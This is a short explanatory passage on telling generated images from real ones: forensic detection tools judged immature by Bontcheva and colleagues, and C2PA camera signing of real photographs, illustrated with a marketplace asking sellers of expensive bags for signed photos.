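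Forensic software tries to recognise generated pictures without relying on a mark, but Bontcheva and colleagues judged that such tools were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. Another approach is to mark real photographs. According to C2PA, a camera that supports its standard can sign each picture as it takes it, and a marketplace could ask sellers of expensive bags for signed photos. This would be hard on sellers with older phones, and it would work only if the marketplace's upload system kept the signature.
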